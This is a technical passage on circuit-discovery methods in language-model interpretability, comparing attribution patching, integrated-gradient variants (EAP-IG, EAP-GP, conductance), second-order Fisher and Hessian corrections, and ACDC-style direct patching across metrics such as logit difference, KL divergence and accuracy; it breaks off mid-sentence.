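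Recent evidence for log-odds comes from training-data attribution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on invented facts and then used gradients to find the training documents that had taught it each fact. The gradient of the usual loss, −ln p, is (1 − p) times that of the negative log-odds, so it nearly vanishes for tokens that the model predicts confidently, which are often the ones that state the fact. In one test, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the right documents with the usual loss and 35% with log-odds. It recovered all of them when it also scored each document by its top ten tokens alone. The same factor of 1 − p shrinks the slope of log-probability in attribution patching. However, the paper took gradients with respect to weights and scored documents, so its result doesn't establish that log-odds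 would improve the scores of heads or neurons.

A suitable metric is harder to find for long answers. If a judge decides whether a response is a refusal, no pair of tokens captures the verdict. A researcher can instead write one refusal and one compliant answer and use the difference between their log-probabilities. Both texts are fixed in advance, so the model doesn't have to pick tokens, which would block the gradient. However, this metric measures the model's preference between those two texts, and the judge would accept many other wordings as refusals.

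A substitute for accuracy measures something different, even when it is easy to find. In the two-component example, the logit-difference score of −1.5 correctly measures how much *a* contributes to the margin, even though patching *a* alone doesn't change the answer. If a researcher wants to know which single change would make the model fail, the correct answer is "neither", but they would conclude otherwise from the logit difference. The margin is usually more informative for finding components that jointly produce the answer, but accuracy may be what the researcher cares about when confirming that a finished circuit still gets the answers right.

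### The case for keeping KL divergence

Conmy and colleagues, who introduced ACDC, called KL divergence the "least flawed" of the metrics they tried. It applies to any next-token prediction task and has a fixed target, since it is zero only when the circuit reproduces the model's output. Logit difference, by contrast, has no upper limit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes the share of logit difference recovered as a standard measure, but notes that a circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's.

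The choice of metric matters a great deal when a search tries to maximize it. On the indirect-object task, Conmy and colleagues found circuits with logit differences above 15. Maximizing logit difference rewards deleting the heads that work against the right answer, and the search failed to find those heads at any threshold. With KL divergence, the search did find them, but only at a threshold low enough to admit many heads outside the known circuit.

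ACDC performed better with KL divergence than with the task metric on two tasks. On the indirect-object task, the area under the curve was 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with logit difference. On the greater-than task, it was 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with probability difference. The two scores were nearly equal on the docstring task, at 0.982 and 0.972. The original researchers had found these circuits using the task metrics, so the test was not biased towards KL divergence.

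Attribution patching instead differentiates the metric once and ranks edges by absolute score, so it does not discard components for having a negative role. In the experiments of Syed and colleagues, edges from the opposing heads tended to have clearly positive scores, because corrupting them raises the logit difference, and ranking by absolute score keeps them. The overshooting that Conmy and colleagues observed is therefore a much stronger argument against maximising logit difference than against differentiating it.

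Conmy and colleagues also tested a gradient score that matches attribution patching except for an absolute value and a rescaling within each layer. With this score, the task metrics beat KL divergence on all three tasks, by 0.01 to 0.05. The KL results, with areas between 0.69 and 0.81, are puzzling because scores that are all exactly zero can't produce a ranking. The rescaling may have magnified rounding errors, or the gradient may have been taken somewhere other than the clean run.

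KL divergence has its own drawback, which *Beyond Patching* describes as a loss of direction. In the two-component example, a patch that lowers the gap from 2 to 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 0.17, and one that raises it to 3.5 gives 0.08. Both values are positive, so they don't distinguish a component that helps the right answer from one that hinders it. *Beyond Patching* recommends KL divergence for tasks with several valid answers, but uses differences in logits or probabilities for its twelve tasks.

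A researcher can use one metric to find a circuit and another to test it. Ranking edges by the gradient of logit difference avoids the zero gradient, and testing the resulting circuit with KL divergence still penalises it for overshooting. This works only if the researcher can specify the task's answers. For open-ended behaviour, researchers who want to use KL divergence need another way to get a useful score from it.

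### Zeros that remain

Changing the metric removes the zeros caused by a metric at its minimum or by a step function. It doesn't help when a step inside the network is flat or when the effects of different routes cancel. In the earlier example of an attention head that switches from one position to another, the metric was already logit difference, and the estimate was still far too small.

Zhang and Wang measured how much the choice among smooth metrics affects attribution patching's error. They scored the inputs of 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M. The error was 33.3% for the raw logit of the right answer, 38.9% for logit difference, and 40.9% for each of probability, log-probability and cross-entropy. The confidence intervals overlap substantially. Every estimate passes through the neuron's curved activation function before reaching the metric, so a better metric could remove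 only part of the error.

The differences between models and tasks were much larger. With log-probability as the metric, the error for the five most important components ranged from 7% for Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task to 69% for Pythia-410M on factual recall. The models, prompts and corruptions all varied, so these figures don't isolate a single cause, but they show that a smooth metric with a nonzero slope can still give very poor estimates.

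## The case for averaging gradients along a path

For the zeros that a change of metric can't remove, another view is that the gradient is still useful, but researchers take it at the wrong point and should instead average it along the path from the clean run to the corrupted one. KL divergence has zero gradient at the clean run but not along the rest of the path. An attention head that is saturated in both runs must still be steep somewhere between them, because its output changes.

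### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) developed this idea as integrated gradients, a way to score a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. The paper illustrates the problem with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output changes by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the slope times the change in x is zero. The average slope over the interval is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 gives the correct change of 1.

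When several numbers differ between the two runs, the method moves them all together in a straight line. Let a be the list of clean values, δ the list of differences between the corrupted values and the clean ones, and t the fraction of the way travelled from clean to corrupted. The score of the i-th number is

scoreᵢ = δᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂M(a + tδ)/∂aᵢ dt

Attribution patching uses the slope at t = 0 in place of the average. The gain from averaging is a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the total change in the metric:

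Σᵢ scoreᵢ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

By the chain rule, the metric changes along the path at a rate of Σᵢ δᵢ ∂M/∂aᵢ. Integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change in the metric, and integrating each term separately gives the individual scores, so the scores sum to the total change. If the metric differs between the two runs, the scores therefore can't all be zero. If only one aᵢ differs between the runs, its score is exactly the effect that activation patching would measure.

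In the two-component example, take KL divergence as the metric and move *a* from 1.5 to 0 while *b* stays at 1.5. The exact integral is 0.168, which is the true effect of the patch, whereas attribution patching gave 0. In practice, a sum over a few points approximates the integral. With five steps, the usual scheme takes the slope at gaps of 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2, and the slopes are −0.191, −0.131, −0.079, −0.035 and 0. Their average is −0.087, and multiplying it by the change in *a*, −1.5, gives an estimate of 0.131.

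This is too low because each of the five slopes is taken at the flatter end of the stretch it represents, and the last is taken at the clean run itself, where the slope is zero. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, avoid this by taking each slope in the middle of its stretch. This needs no extra computation, and the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. In the example, five midpoints give 0.168.

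Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in the metric, and using more steps if the two differ.

### EAP-IG

Following one component along its own path saves nothing, since five forward and backward passes then approximate what a single patch measures exactly. The method is only worthwhile if one path serves every component. Hanna and colleagues achieve this in EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) by blending the two prompts. No text is 40% one prompt and 60% another, but the model turns tokens into vectors before doing anything else, and a researcher can mix those vectors in any proportion. The score of an edge from component u to component v is

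score(u→v) = (u′ − u) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∇ᵥM( e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) )

Here u and u′ are the clean and corrupted outputs of the first component, e and e′ are the clean and corrupted token vectors, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient at the input of v. Each of the m blends takes one forward and one backward pass, which give the slopes for all edges at once. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which makes the method about five times as slow as attribution patching. With KL divergence as the metric, only the last of the five gradients is zero.

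Averaging also helps when the flat step is inside the network. In the earlier attention example, where the score gap goes from 6 to −6, the attention weight fell by 0.995, but the slope at the clean end predicted a fall of only 0.03. If the score gap moves evenly along the path, the five-step average predicts 0.984. The estimate gets worse when the switch is more abrupt relative to the step spacing. For a gap that goes from 20 to −20, the weight falls by almost 1, but the five-step average predicts only 0.28.

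Moving all the components together also changes what the scores mean, because they divide up the joint effect of patching every component. In the two-component example, suppose *a* and *b* move in proportion to the blend, so the gap goes from 2 to −1. With exact integration, each component gets a score of 0.414 for KL divergence. The two scores add up to 0.829, the divergence after patching both. Patching either component alone gives only 0.168, less than half its score.

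This division can give an important component a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x, y) along the straight line between (0, 0) and (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x because x is the smaller input along that line, but setting y alone to 0 would also reduce the output from 1 to 0. Completeness guarantees only the sum of the scores, so it prevents them from all being zero but still allows a zero for a component that a real patch would identify.

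### How much the circuits improve

Hanna and colleagues scored the edges in GPT-2 small for six tasks, using attribution patching, EAP-IG or real patches. They then built circuits of increasing size from each set of scores and compared the circuits' faithfulness.

The largest gains came on two tasks. One was subject–verb agreement, in which the model continues a phrase such as "The keys on the cabinet" with a verb, and the corrupted prompt changes "keys" to "key". Circuits from attribution patching had zero faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges. Many of their heads had no incoming edges in the circuit, so a clean-up step deleted them, and at 100 and 200 edges nothing remained. Attribution patching gave too low a score to the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, which a faithful circuit needs. EAP-IG ranked that edge highly.

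The other task was hypernymy, in which the model completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit, while attribution patching's circuit was only about half as faithful. Attribution patching used a difference in probabilities as its metric on both tasks, so its failures did not come from a metric at its minimum. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about the hypernymy result because even the circuits found with real patches were less faithful. The EAP-IG circuit may score well partly because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

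The gains were smaller on other tasks. EAP-IG improved faithfulness by at least 0.2 when the model had to name a capital's country, and by about 0.1 in small circuits for the greater-than task. On a task about gender stereotypes, both gradient methods reached faithfulness above 0.8 but scored lower than real patches in circuits of up to 500 edges.

On the indirect-object task with logit difference, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found with real patches quickly exceeded 0.8. EAP-IG did not have this shortfall with KL divergence. A metric that is useless for attribution patching can therefore be the better choice when gradients are averaged. However, rounding can make KL divergence infinite. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found this in the open model Pythia-160M, where some very small probabilities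 were rounded to exactly zero. Calculating log-probabilities directly from the logits should avoid this.

EAP-IG found better circuits than attribution patching, but it did not always estimate individual effects better. On every task, its scores had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the measured effects, higher than attribution patching's. But its typical error was not consistently smaller, and it ranked the full set of edges less accurately. It was better at identifying the few dozen most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

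A precise integral doesn't seem necessary. Hanna and colleagues varied the number of steps on three tasks, and anything from three to fifty steps gave similar faithfulness. They also tried averaging just two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the corrupted run, which matched EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. In the two-component example, this two-gradient average gives each component 0.459 for KL divergence, closer to the exact 0.414 than the 0.324 from five-step EAP-IG. It fails for the attention head that is flat in both runs, again predicting a fall of 0.03.

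Hanna and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. Wu and colleagues still describe EAP-IG as the state of the art, but they point out a flaw in how it applies integrated gradients to a network's internal parts. The token vectors move evenly along the path, but the activations that depend on them generally don't. EAP-IG weights every gradient equally, whether or not the activation is changing at that point. The proof of completeness therefore does not extend to edges inside the model, although *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, credits EAP-IG with completeness.

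Wu and colleagues instead use conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation at that step. Their method restores completeness for any set of edges that together carry everything to the output. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same larger set and found a circuit from each. The circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, at similar levels of faithfulness.

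Conductance can still produce false zeros. Suppose the metric is the product of two activations, x and y, which are both 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. As the blend moves from corrupted to clean, x rises during the first fifth of the path and y during the second fifth. EAP-IG then gives x a score of size 0.7 and y one of 0.9, which add up to 1.6 even though the metric changes by only 1. Conductance gives x a score of 0 and y a score of size 1, because y was still 0 while x was changing. The zero for x is false, since replacing either activation in the clean run with its corrupted value would lower the metric from 1 to 0.

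### Adapting the path to the model

Completeness holds for other smooth paths between the same endpoints, so the straight line is a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it as the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. However, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) notes that later work found other paths that satisfy the same requirements. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) prefers the straight line to paths that change one input at a time, because it usually stays closer to the model's training data.

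Zhang and colleagues, who proposed EAP-GP, argue that the straight line spends too long in flat regions. Because the gradient on the edge they examined was close to zero near both ends of the line, a five-step average includes points that contribute almost nothing. EAP-GP lets the model determine the path. It starts at the clean activation and repeatedly steps in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its corrupted output:

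next point = current point − g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the squared distance between the two outputs. Dividing by its length ‖g‖ keeps the steps from shrinking when the gradient is small. The score is the activation difference times the average gradient of the metric over the points visited.

EAP-GP's largest reported gain over EAP-IG was on the indirect-object task. In circuits that kept 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges, faithfulness was 56.9% with attribution patching, 62.4% with EAP-IG and 80.1% with EAP-GP. The improvement of "up to 17.7%" in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points between the last two. The gains were smaller on tasks where EAP-IG already did well. Faithfulness rose from 97.6% to 99.8% on the greater-than task and from 90.8% to 92.7% on the gender task.

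EAP-GP also takes longer, because constructing each point of the path requires its own forward and backward pass. *CircuitKIT* reports that it takes roughly twice as long as EAP-IG for the same number of steps. Zhang and colleagues measured a larger difference on the indirect-object task, with EAP-GP taking 232.5 seconds and EAP-IG 49.7.

It is less clear why the new path works. Flat stretches don't cause errors in an exact integral, because the metric doesn't change there. When an approximation has too few useful points, the usual fix is to take more steps, but Hanna and colleagues found that extra steps helped little on this same task. EAP-GP also no longer approximates a path integral. Its score multiplies the average gradient by the overall activation difference, not by the movement at each step, and its update rule doesn't make the path end at the corrupted activation.

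Using more than five steps sometimes made EAP-GP's circuits less faithful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradient guiding the path shrinks near the corrupted output, so dividing by its length magnifies noise. This is again the problem of a metric at its minimum, since the squared distance is smallest where the path is supposed to end. The evidence for EAP-GP is therefore the faithfulness of its circuits, not the completeness theorem.

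### Why the average is also zero for a step function

All these methods need the metric to have a slope somewhere along the path. KL divergence does, but accuracy does not. In the two-component example, patching both *a* and *b* takes the gap from 2 to −1 and accuracy from 1 to 0. Along the straight line, both components fall together, and the gap reaches zero when each is 0.5, which is where accuracy drops. Accuracy is flat everywhere else on the line, and a single point adds nothing to the integral because it has no width. Both *a* and *b* therefore score 0, and the scores sum to 0 although accuracy has changed by −1.

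The same argument applies to any metric that takes discrete values, along any path that crosses its thresholds a finite number of times. Between crossings the metric is constant, so its gradient is zero. It therefore doesn't help to take more steps, bend the path as EAP-GP does, or weight the gradients by conductance.

The table compares real patches with exact path averages for the two-component example.

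| Metric | Real patch of *a* alone | Path average, moving *a* alone | Real patch of *a* and *b* | Path average, moving both (sum of scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 | −3 |
| KL divergence | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

This doesn't contradict the completeness theorem of Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires a function to be differentiable almost everywhere and, according to a footnote, continuous everywhere. Accuracy meets the first condition, since it lacks a derivative only at the threshold, but it isn't continuous there. Hanna and colleagues mention only differentiability when they explain why some point on the path must have a nonzero gradient. Their metrics were all continuous, so this doesn't affect their results, but their explanation doesn't justify using EAP-IG with accuracy or a judge's verdict.

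Strictly, continuity is not enough. The Cantor function, for example, is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere. The exact condition is absolute continuity, which requires the function's change over any interval to equal the integral of its slope. Common neural network components such as ReLU and softmax satisfy this condition, so in practice one need only check whether the metric jumps.

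A researcher could replace the jump with a steep S-curve, such as 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/w)), where a smaller w makes the curve steeper. The theorem applies for any w above zero, and as w shrinks, the exact scores of *a* and *b* both approach −0.5, which divides the lost accuracy sensibly. But the curve then has a noticeable slope only in a narrow band around the threshold, and the sampled points have to land in that band. With w = 0.1, five steps give each component a score of −0.37. With w = 0.01, all five points miss the band and the scores are smaller than a millionth in magnitude. Smoothing also changes the metric, and logit difference and log-odds are simpler substitutes.

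ReLU networks don't have this difficulty, even though their slopes change abruptly. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that integrated gradients for such a network agree with those for smooth approximations to it. For accuracy, the two disagree, because the attributions for the smooth approximations approach −0.5 per component while those for the step function are 0.

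Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, faced the same problem in explaining lending decisions. Many lending models consist of decision trees, so their output is a step function. The method keeps the ordinary integral for the continuous stretches of the path and adds separate credit for each jump. If a jump happens because one input crosses a threshold, that input gets credit for the whole change. If several inputs cross thresholds at the same point, the method averages their credit over the orders in which they could have crossed.

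Their rule covers thresholds on single inputs, but accuracy in the two-component example depends on the sum of *a* and *b*. By symmetry, each should still get half the credit. In either case, the size of the jump is measured by running forward passes on both sides of it, not by taking a gradient.

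## The case for using second derivatives

Averaging gradients along a path deals with a zero gradient by moving away from the point where it occurs. Second-derivative methods stay at the clean run and measure how the metric curves there. A bowl is flat at its lowest point whether its sides are steep or shallow, but its second derivative there is larger when the sides are steep. When the gradient is zero, the first-order term in the Taylor series behind attribution patching vanishes, and the curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ, is usually the largest one left.

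Researchers used this idea to shrink neural networks long before they applied it to interpretability. Optimal Brain Damage, a method that LeCun and colleagues published in 1990, deletes a trained network's least important weights. As *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) explains, the method assumes that training has brought the loss's gradient with respect to the weights to zero, so it drops the first-order term and uses curvature to rank the weights. Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, so the estimated rise in the loss is ½w² times the loss's second derivative with respect to that weight. The method ignores interactions between weights.

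### The curvature of KL divergence

The slope of the KL divergence with respect to the logit of token k is q(k) − p(k), where p is the clean distribution and q the patched one. To get the second derivatives, differentiate this slope with respect to each logit. Only q changes, and the softmax formula gives q(k)(1 − q(k)) for the token's own logit and −q(j)q(k) for the logit of any other token j. On the clean run q = p, so the matrix of second derivatives is

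F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has p(j)p(k) in row j and column k. F is the Fisher information of the prediction, a standard statistical measure of how sensitive a distribution is to its parameters, which in this case are the logits. If a patch changes the logits by Δz, then

KL ≈ ½ ΔzᵀFΔz = ½ [ Σ p(i)Δzᵢ² − (Σ p(i)Δzᵢ)² ]

The bracketed term is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by each token's clean probability. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) points out that it is zero only when the patch shifts every logit by the same amount. Such a shift doesn't change the softmax's output.

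The remaining step is to get from the activation to the logits. The Jacobian J is the matrix of slopes of every logit with respect to every number in the activation, so Jδ is a first-order estimate of Δz. Substituting it gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀJᵀFJδ

This seems to leave something out, because the logits are a curved function of the activation and J contains only slopes. Liu and colleagues show that nothing is missing at second order. By the chain rule, the full matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, is

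H = JᵀFJ + Σₖ (∂KL/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ

The sum contains all of the network's own curvature, but each term is multiplied by a slope of the KL divergence. Those slopes are zero on the clean run, so the sum is zero and JᵀFJ is the exact Hessian. The same zero gradient that makes attribution patching fail therefore allows the Hessian to be computed from only first derivatives of the network. Liu and colleagues derived this expansion for the words of a prompt, and Shafran and Geva (2026) derived it for internal activations in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*.

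In the two-component example, the clean probability of the right token is 0.881, so the curvature with respect to the gap is 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105. Patching *a* lowers the gap by 1.5, so the second-order estimate is ½ × 0.105 × 1.5² = 0.118. The true KL divergence is 0.168, and attribution patching's estimate was 0.

Computing Jδ separately for each component would take about as many passes as real patching. The Fisher information can also be written as an average over the tokens the model might predict, a form that Liu and colleagues give as well. For a patch δ it becomes

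KL ≈ ½ Σᵧ p(y) [∇ₐ ln p(y) · δ]²

The bracket is an ordinary attribution patching score with the log-probability of token y as the metric. A researcher can run attribution patching for several possible next tokens, square each component's scores, average the squares weighted by the tokens' probabilities, and halve the result. Each backward pass gives scores for every component. In the example, the score for *a* is −0.179 with the right token and 1.321 with the wrong one, which again gives 0.118. The wrong token has a probability of only 12% but contributes 88% of that total, so an estimate based on a few sampled tokens could be noisy.

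### How well the expansion predicts KL divergence

For small changes, the expansion is very accurate. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared predicted and measured KL divergence in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The 11 models tested had 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The median ratio of the two divergences was 1.000.

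Shafran and Geva also tested larger changes, pushing activations in 64 random directions at 14 strengths, from 0.3 to 128, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They report that the predictions closely tracked the measured divergence. Random directions are probably an easier test than patches. These models' outputs were sensitive mainly to a small set of directions, equivalent to about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and a random direction mostly misses them. Directions computed from the difference between two sets of real activations had 90% more effect on the logits than random ones. A patch is also a difference between real activations, so the predictions may become inaccurate at a smaller size for patches than for random directions.

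The estimate can be too high or too low. A patch that raises the gap in the two-component example by 1.5 gets the same estimate as one that lowers it by 1.5, because squaring removes the sign. The true values are 0.082 and 0.168 respectively, and the estimate is 0.118 for both. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) states more generally that neither the KL divergence nor its quadratic approximation is an upper bound on the other. *FishBack* (2026) uses the expansion to choose directions for steering a model, but relies on it only where the second-order term dominates.

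The estimate is worst when the model is very confident. If the clean gap were 10, the curvature p(1 − p) would be only 0.000045. A patch that lowered the gap by 12 would reverse the prediction and produce a KL divergence of 2.13, but the estimate would be 0.003. Ranking patches by this estimate could easily place this one below a patch that barely matters.

Liu and colleagues based an attribution method, Fisher Scope, on the expansion. It uses only the direction in the model's final hidden state to which the prediction is most sensitive, so that it needs just one backward pass. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, this direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average. A word's score is the size of the gradient of the hidden state's component along that direction with respect to the word's vector.

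To test the scores, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of words and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. Across six models and two datasets, either Fisher Scope or a companion method that attributes the model's confidence significantly beat the best existing gradient method in 10 of 12 comparisons, with Fisher Scope accounting for six of the wins. The margins were often small. For LLaMA-3.2 3B on a dataset of story passages, Fisher Scope's summary score was 1.17, compared with 1.12 for the best existing method and 0.23 for deleting random words. These results show that the curvature of KL divergence can identify important words. However, Fisher Scope uses no activation difference, so the test doesn't measure how well the expansion estimates the effect of a particular patch.

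The expansion also removes only the zeros that come from the metric. A component with no first-order effect on the logits still scores zero, because J appears in the formula. Patching such a component changes the logits in proportion to δ², and the KL divergence grows with the square of that change, so it starts at the fourth power of δ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) separates the quadratic and fourth-power parts for changes to the weights of Pythia-1B.

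### Correcting the gradient with a Hessian-vector product

For metrics other than KL divergence, the network's curvature doesn't drop out. This makes the second derivatives harder to compute, but it also means they can help when the flat step is inside the network. Zhang and Wang start from the error of attribution patching, which is the measured effect minus the estimate:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

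Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate leaves an error of at most a constant times the cube of δ's length, provided the second derivatives don't change too abruptly along the patch. For small patches, the added term therefore removes most of the original error.

Storing H would be impractical, since an activation of 4,096 numbers has a Hessian with almost 17 million entries. The correction needs only the product Hδ, which automatic differentiation can compute directly:

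1. Run the model and a backward pass to get the gradient g, keeping the record of how the computer calculated it.
2. Multiply g by δ and add up the terms to get a single number, g·δ.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number to the activation, which gives Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of δ and Hδ, halve it, and add it to the original estimate.

With log-probability as the metric in the two-component example, attribution patching estimates that patching *a* lowers the metric by 0.179. The correction adds 0.118, which brings the estimate to 0.297, and the true fall is 0.347. With KL divergence on the clean run, g is zero, so the correction is the whole estimate. It is again 0.118, the same value that the Fisher expansion gives.

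Zhang and Wang also use the correction to judge whether the original estimate is trustworthy. Their reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |first-order estimate|)

A score R well below 1 suggests that the first-order estimate is accurate, and a score near 1 means the missing term is as large as the estimate. When the estimate is zero, the procedure treats R as infinite and always flags the component for correction. This is a sensible safeguard against an isolated false zero, but it also flags components that have no effect. With KL divergence on the clean run, it flags every component, so the score can't narrow the search.

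On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the flagged components to save computation. However, the numerator of R is twice the size of the correction, so computing the score exactly already provides the corrected estimate. The score seems more useful for choosing which components to check with a real patch.

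When a patch is large, the one-step second-order correction can make the estimate worse. For example, if an attention head attends to two positions with a score gap of 2 and a patch changes the gap to −10, the weight on the first position falls by 0.88. The first-order estimate of the fall is 1.26 and the second-order estimate is 7.0, although a weight can't fall by more than 1.

The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts. At the start of each part, it computes a new gradient and a new Hessian-vector product, adds the second-order estimate for that part to the total, and moves the activation forward. The error bound shrinks with the square of K. For the attention head, five steps give a fall of 0.91. For KL divergence in the two-component example, they give an estimate of 0.166, compared with a true value of 0.168. After the first step, the KL divergence is no longer at its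 minimum, so in a real network the later steps need the full Hessian, not just JᵀFJ.

### What the correction achieves in real models

Zhang and Wang measured accuracy on the five components with the largest measured effects. They averaged the absolute errors and divided the average by the range of measured effects across all components. The table gives this error for attention heads in six of their fourteen settings.

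| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

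The metric was log-probability, not KL divergence, so the first-order estimates were generally nonzero. The results show that second derivatives can improve inaccurate first-order estimates, but they don't directly test how well second derivatives work when the first-order estimate is zero.

Correcting an attribution estimate can change which heads a circuit includes. On the indirect-object task, attribution patching ranks head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 27th, although it ranks 7th by measured effect. Its reliability score of 1.32 correctly flags the head. The one-step correction raises its estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, about half the measured effect of 0.765. That moves it up to 12th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would now include it. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, whereas the original study of the circuit by Wang and colleagues lists it as a head that attends to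 the previous token.

Changes like this matter most near the cut-off for inclusion. The correction increased the overlap with the true top 20 heads from 95% to 100%, while the correlation between the full rankings hardly changed.

In Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to patches too large for the Taylor series. With five steps, the error fell to 18%, slightly below that of uncorrected attribution patching. It is unclear why so much error remained. With enough steps, the estimate for a smooth metric should converge on the measured effect, and so should the average of a head's gradient along its own path. Yet that average had an error of 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. The same problem is larger on factual recall. The metric may change abruptly over a very short part of the path, or the estimates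 may differ from the measurements for a reason unrelated to the Taylor series.

The five-step correction had no general advantage over averaged gradients for individual heads. When each method used ten backward passes per head, the two were statistically tied in seven of nine settings and the correction was better in the other two. The correction did better on whole circuits in the MIB benchmark, where it beat both attribution patching and EAP-IG on both summary scores in five of six settings. In the sixth, Gemma-2-2B on the indirect-object task, the area under the faithfulness curve was 3.29 for EAP-IG's circuits and 2.15 for the correction's.

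Computation is a more serious difficulty. The formulas describe patching one component while the others keep their clean values, so an exact correction for each component needs its own second backward pass. That pass takes at least as much computation as the single forward pass of a real patch, and the multi-step version needs several passes per component. If every component is corrected this way, activation patching takes less computation and is exact.

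Zhang and Wang say that one joint calculation can instead provide the corrections for all components. But a joint Hessian-vector product also includes the interactions between components. In the two-component example with KL divergence, *a* would get a score of 0.236, twice the second-order estimate for patching *a* alone. The scores for *a* and *b* would add up to 0.472, the second-order estimate for patching both, so the joint product divides a combined effect between components, much as EAP-IG does. The squared-score formula for KL divergence excludes the interactions because it squares each component's score separately. This makes second derivatives most attractive for KL divergence, the metric that first-order attribution can't handle at all.

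### Where the curvature is zero too

A fully saturated unit has almost no curvature. For the attention head whose score gap goes from 6 to −6, adding the curvature term raises the estimated fall in the weight only from 0.03 to 0.21, while the true fall is 0.995. If the gap goes from 20 to −20, the gradient and curvature terms are both almost zero. Using both terms at each of five steps then gives an estimated fall of 0.28, no better than averaging the gradients over five steps.

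A second-order correction can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the input to a GELU neuron is −3 on the clean run and a patch raises it to 2. The neuron's output rises by 1.96. The first-order estimate of this change is −0.06, and the second-order correction moves the estimate to −0.45 because the function curves slightly downwards at −3 before it turns up.

ReLU networks are a harder case because they are piecewise linear. Methods based on their second derivatives therefore detect no interactions between inputs, as *Explaining Explanations* (2020) notes. It replaces each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth function of similar shape, before differentiating. *SmoothHess* (2023) instead averages the network's output over random noise added to the input, and estimates the second derivatives of this smoothed function from ordinary gradients. Both methods describe a smoothed version of the network, so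 their results depend on the amount of smoothing. The Fisher expansion doesn't need smoothing, because its curvature comes from the softmax at the output, but a ReLU neuron that is off on the clean run still contributes nothing to the slopes in J.

Second derivatives don't help with accuracy and other step functions, whose slope and higher derivatives are all zero. In the two-component example, the reliability score for accuracy is infinite for both components, and the correction is zero.

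## The case for intervening directly

Averaged gradients and second derivatives both fail for accuracy and other step functions. Activation patching needs no derivative because it compares the metric before and after a finite change, so the metric can be KL divergence, accuracy or a judge's verdict. On this view, the gradient is only a way to estimate a patch's effect with less compute, and researchers should run the patch when the estimate fails.

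Intervening directly doesn't require the researcher to choose a path or a number of steps. It also works when the metric is a judge's verdict, but measurement takes longer because the patched model has to write a whole answer for the judge, one token at a time. If the model samples its tokens, the researcher also needs several answers per patch to separate the patch's effect from chance.

### Pruning a circuit edge by edge

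ACDC, the search method that Conmy and colleagues introduced, starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the value on the edge with its value from the corrupted run, and reruns the model. It deletes the edge permanently if

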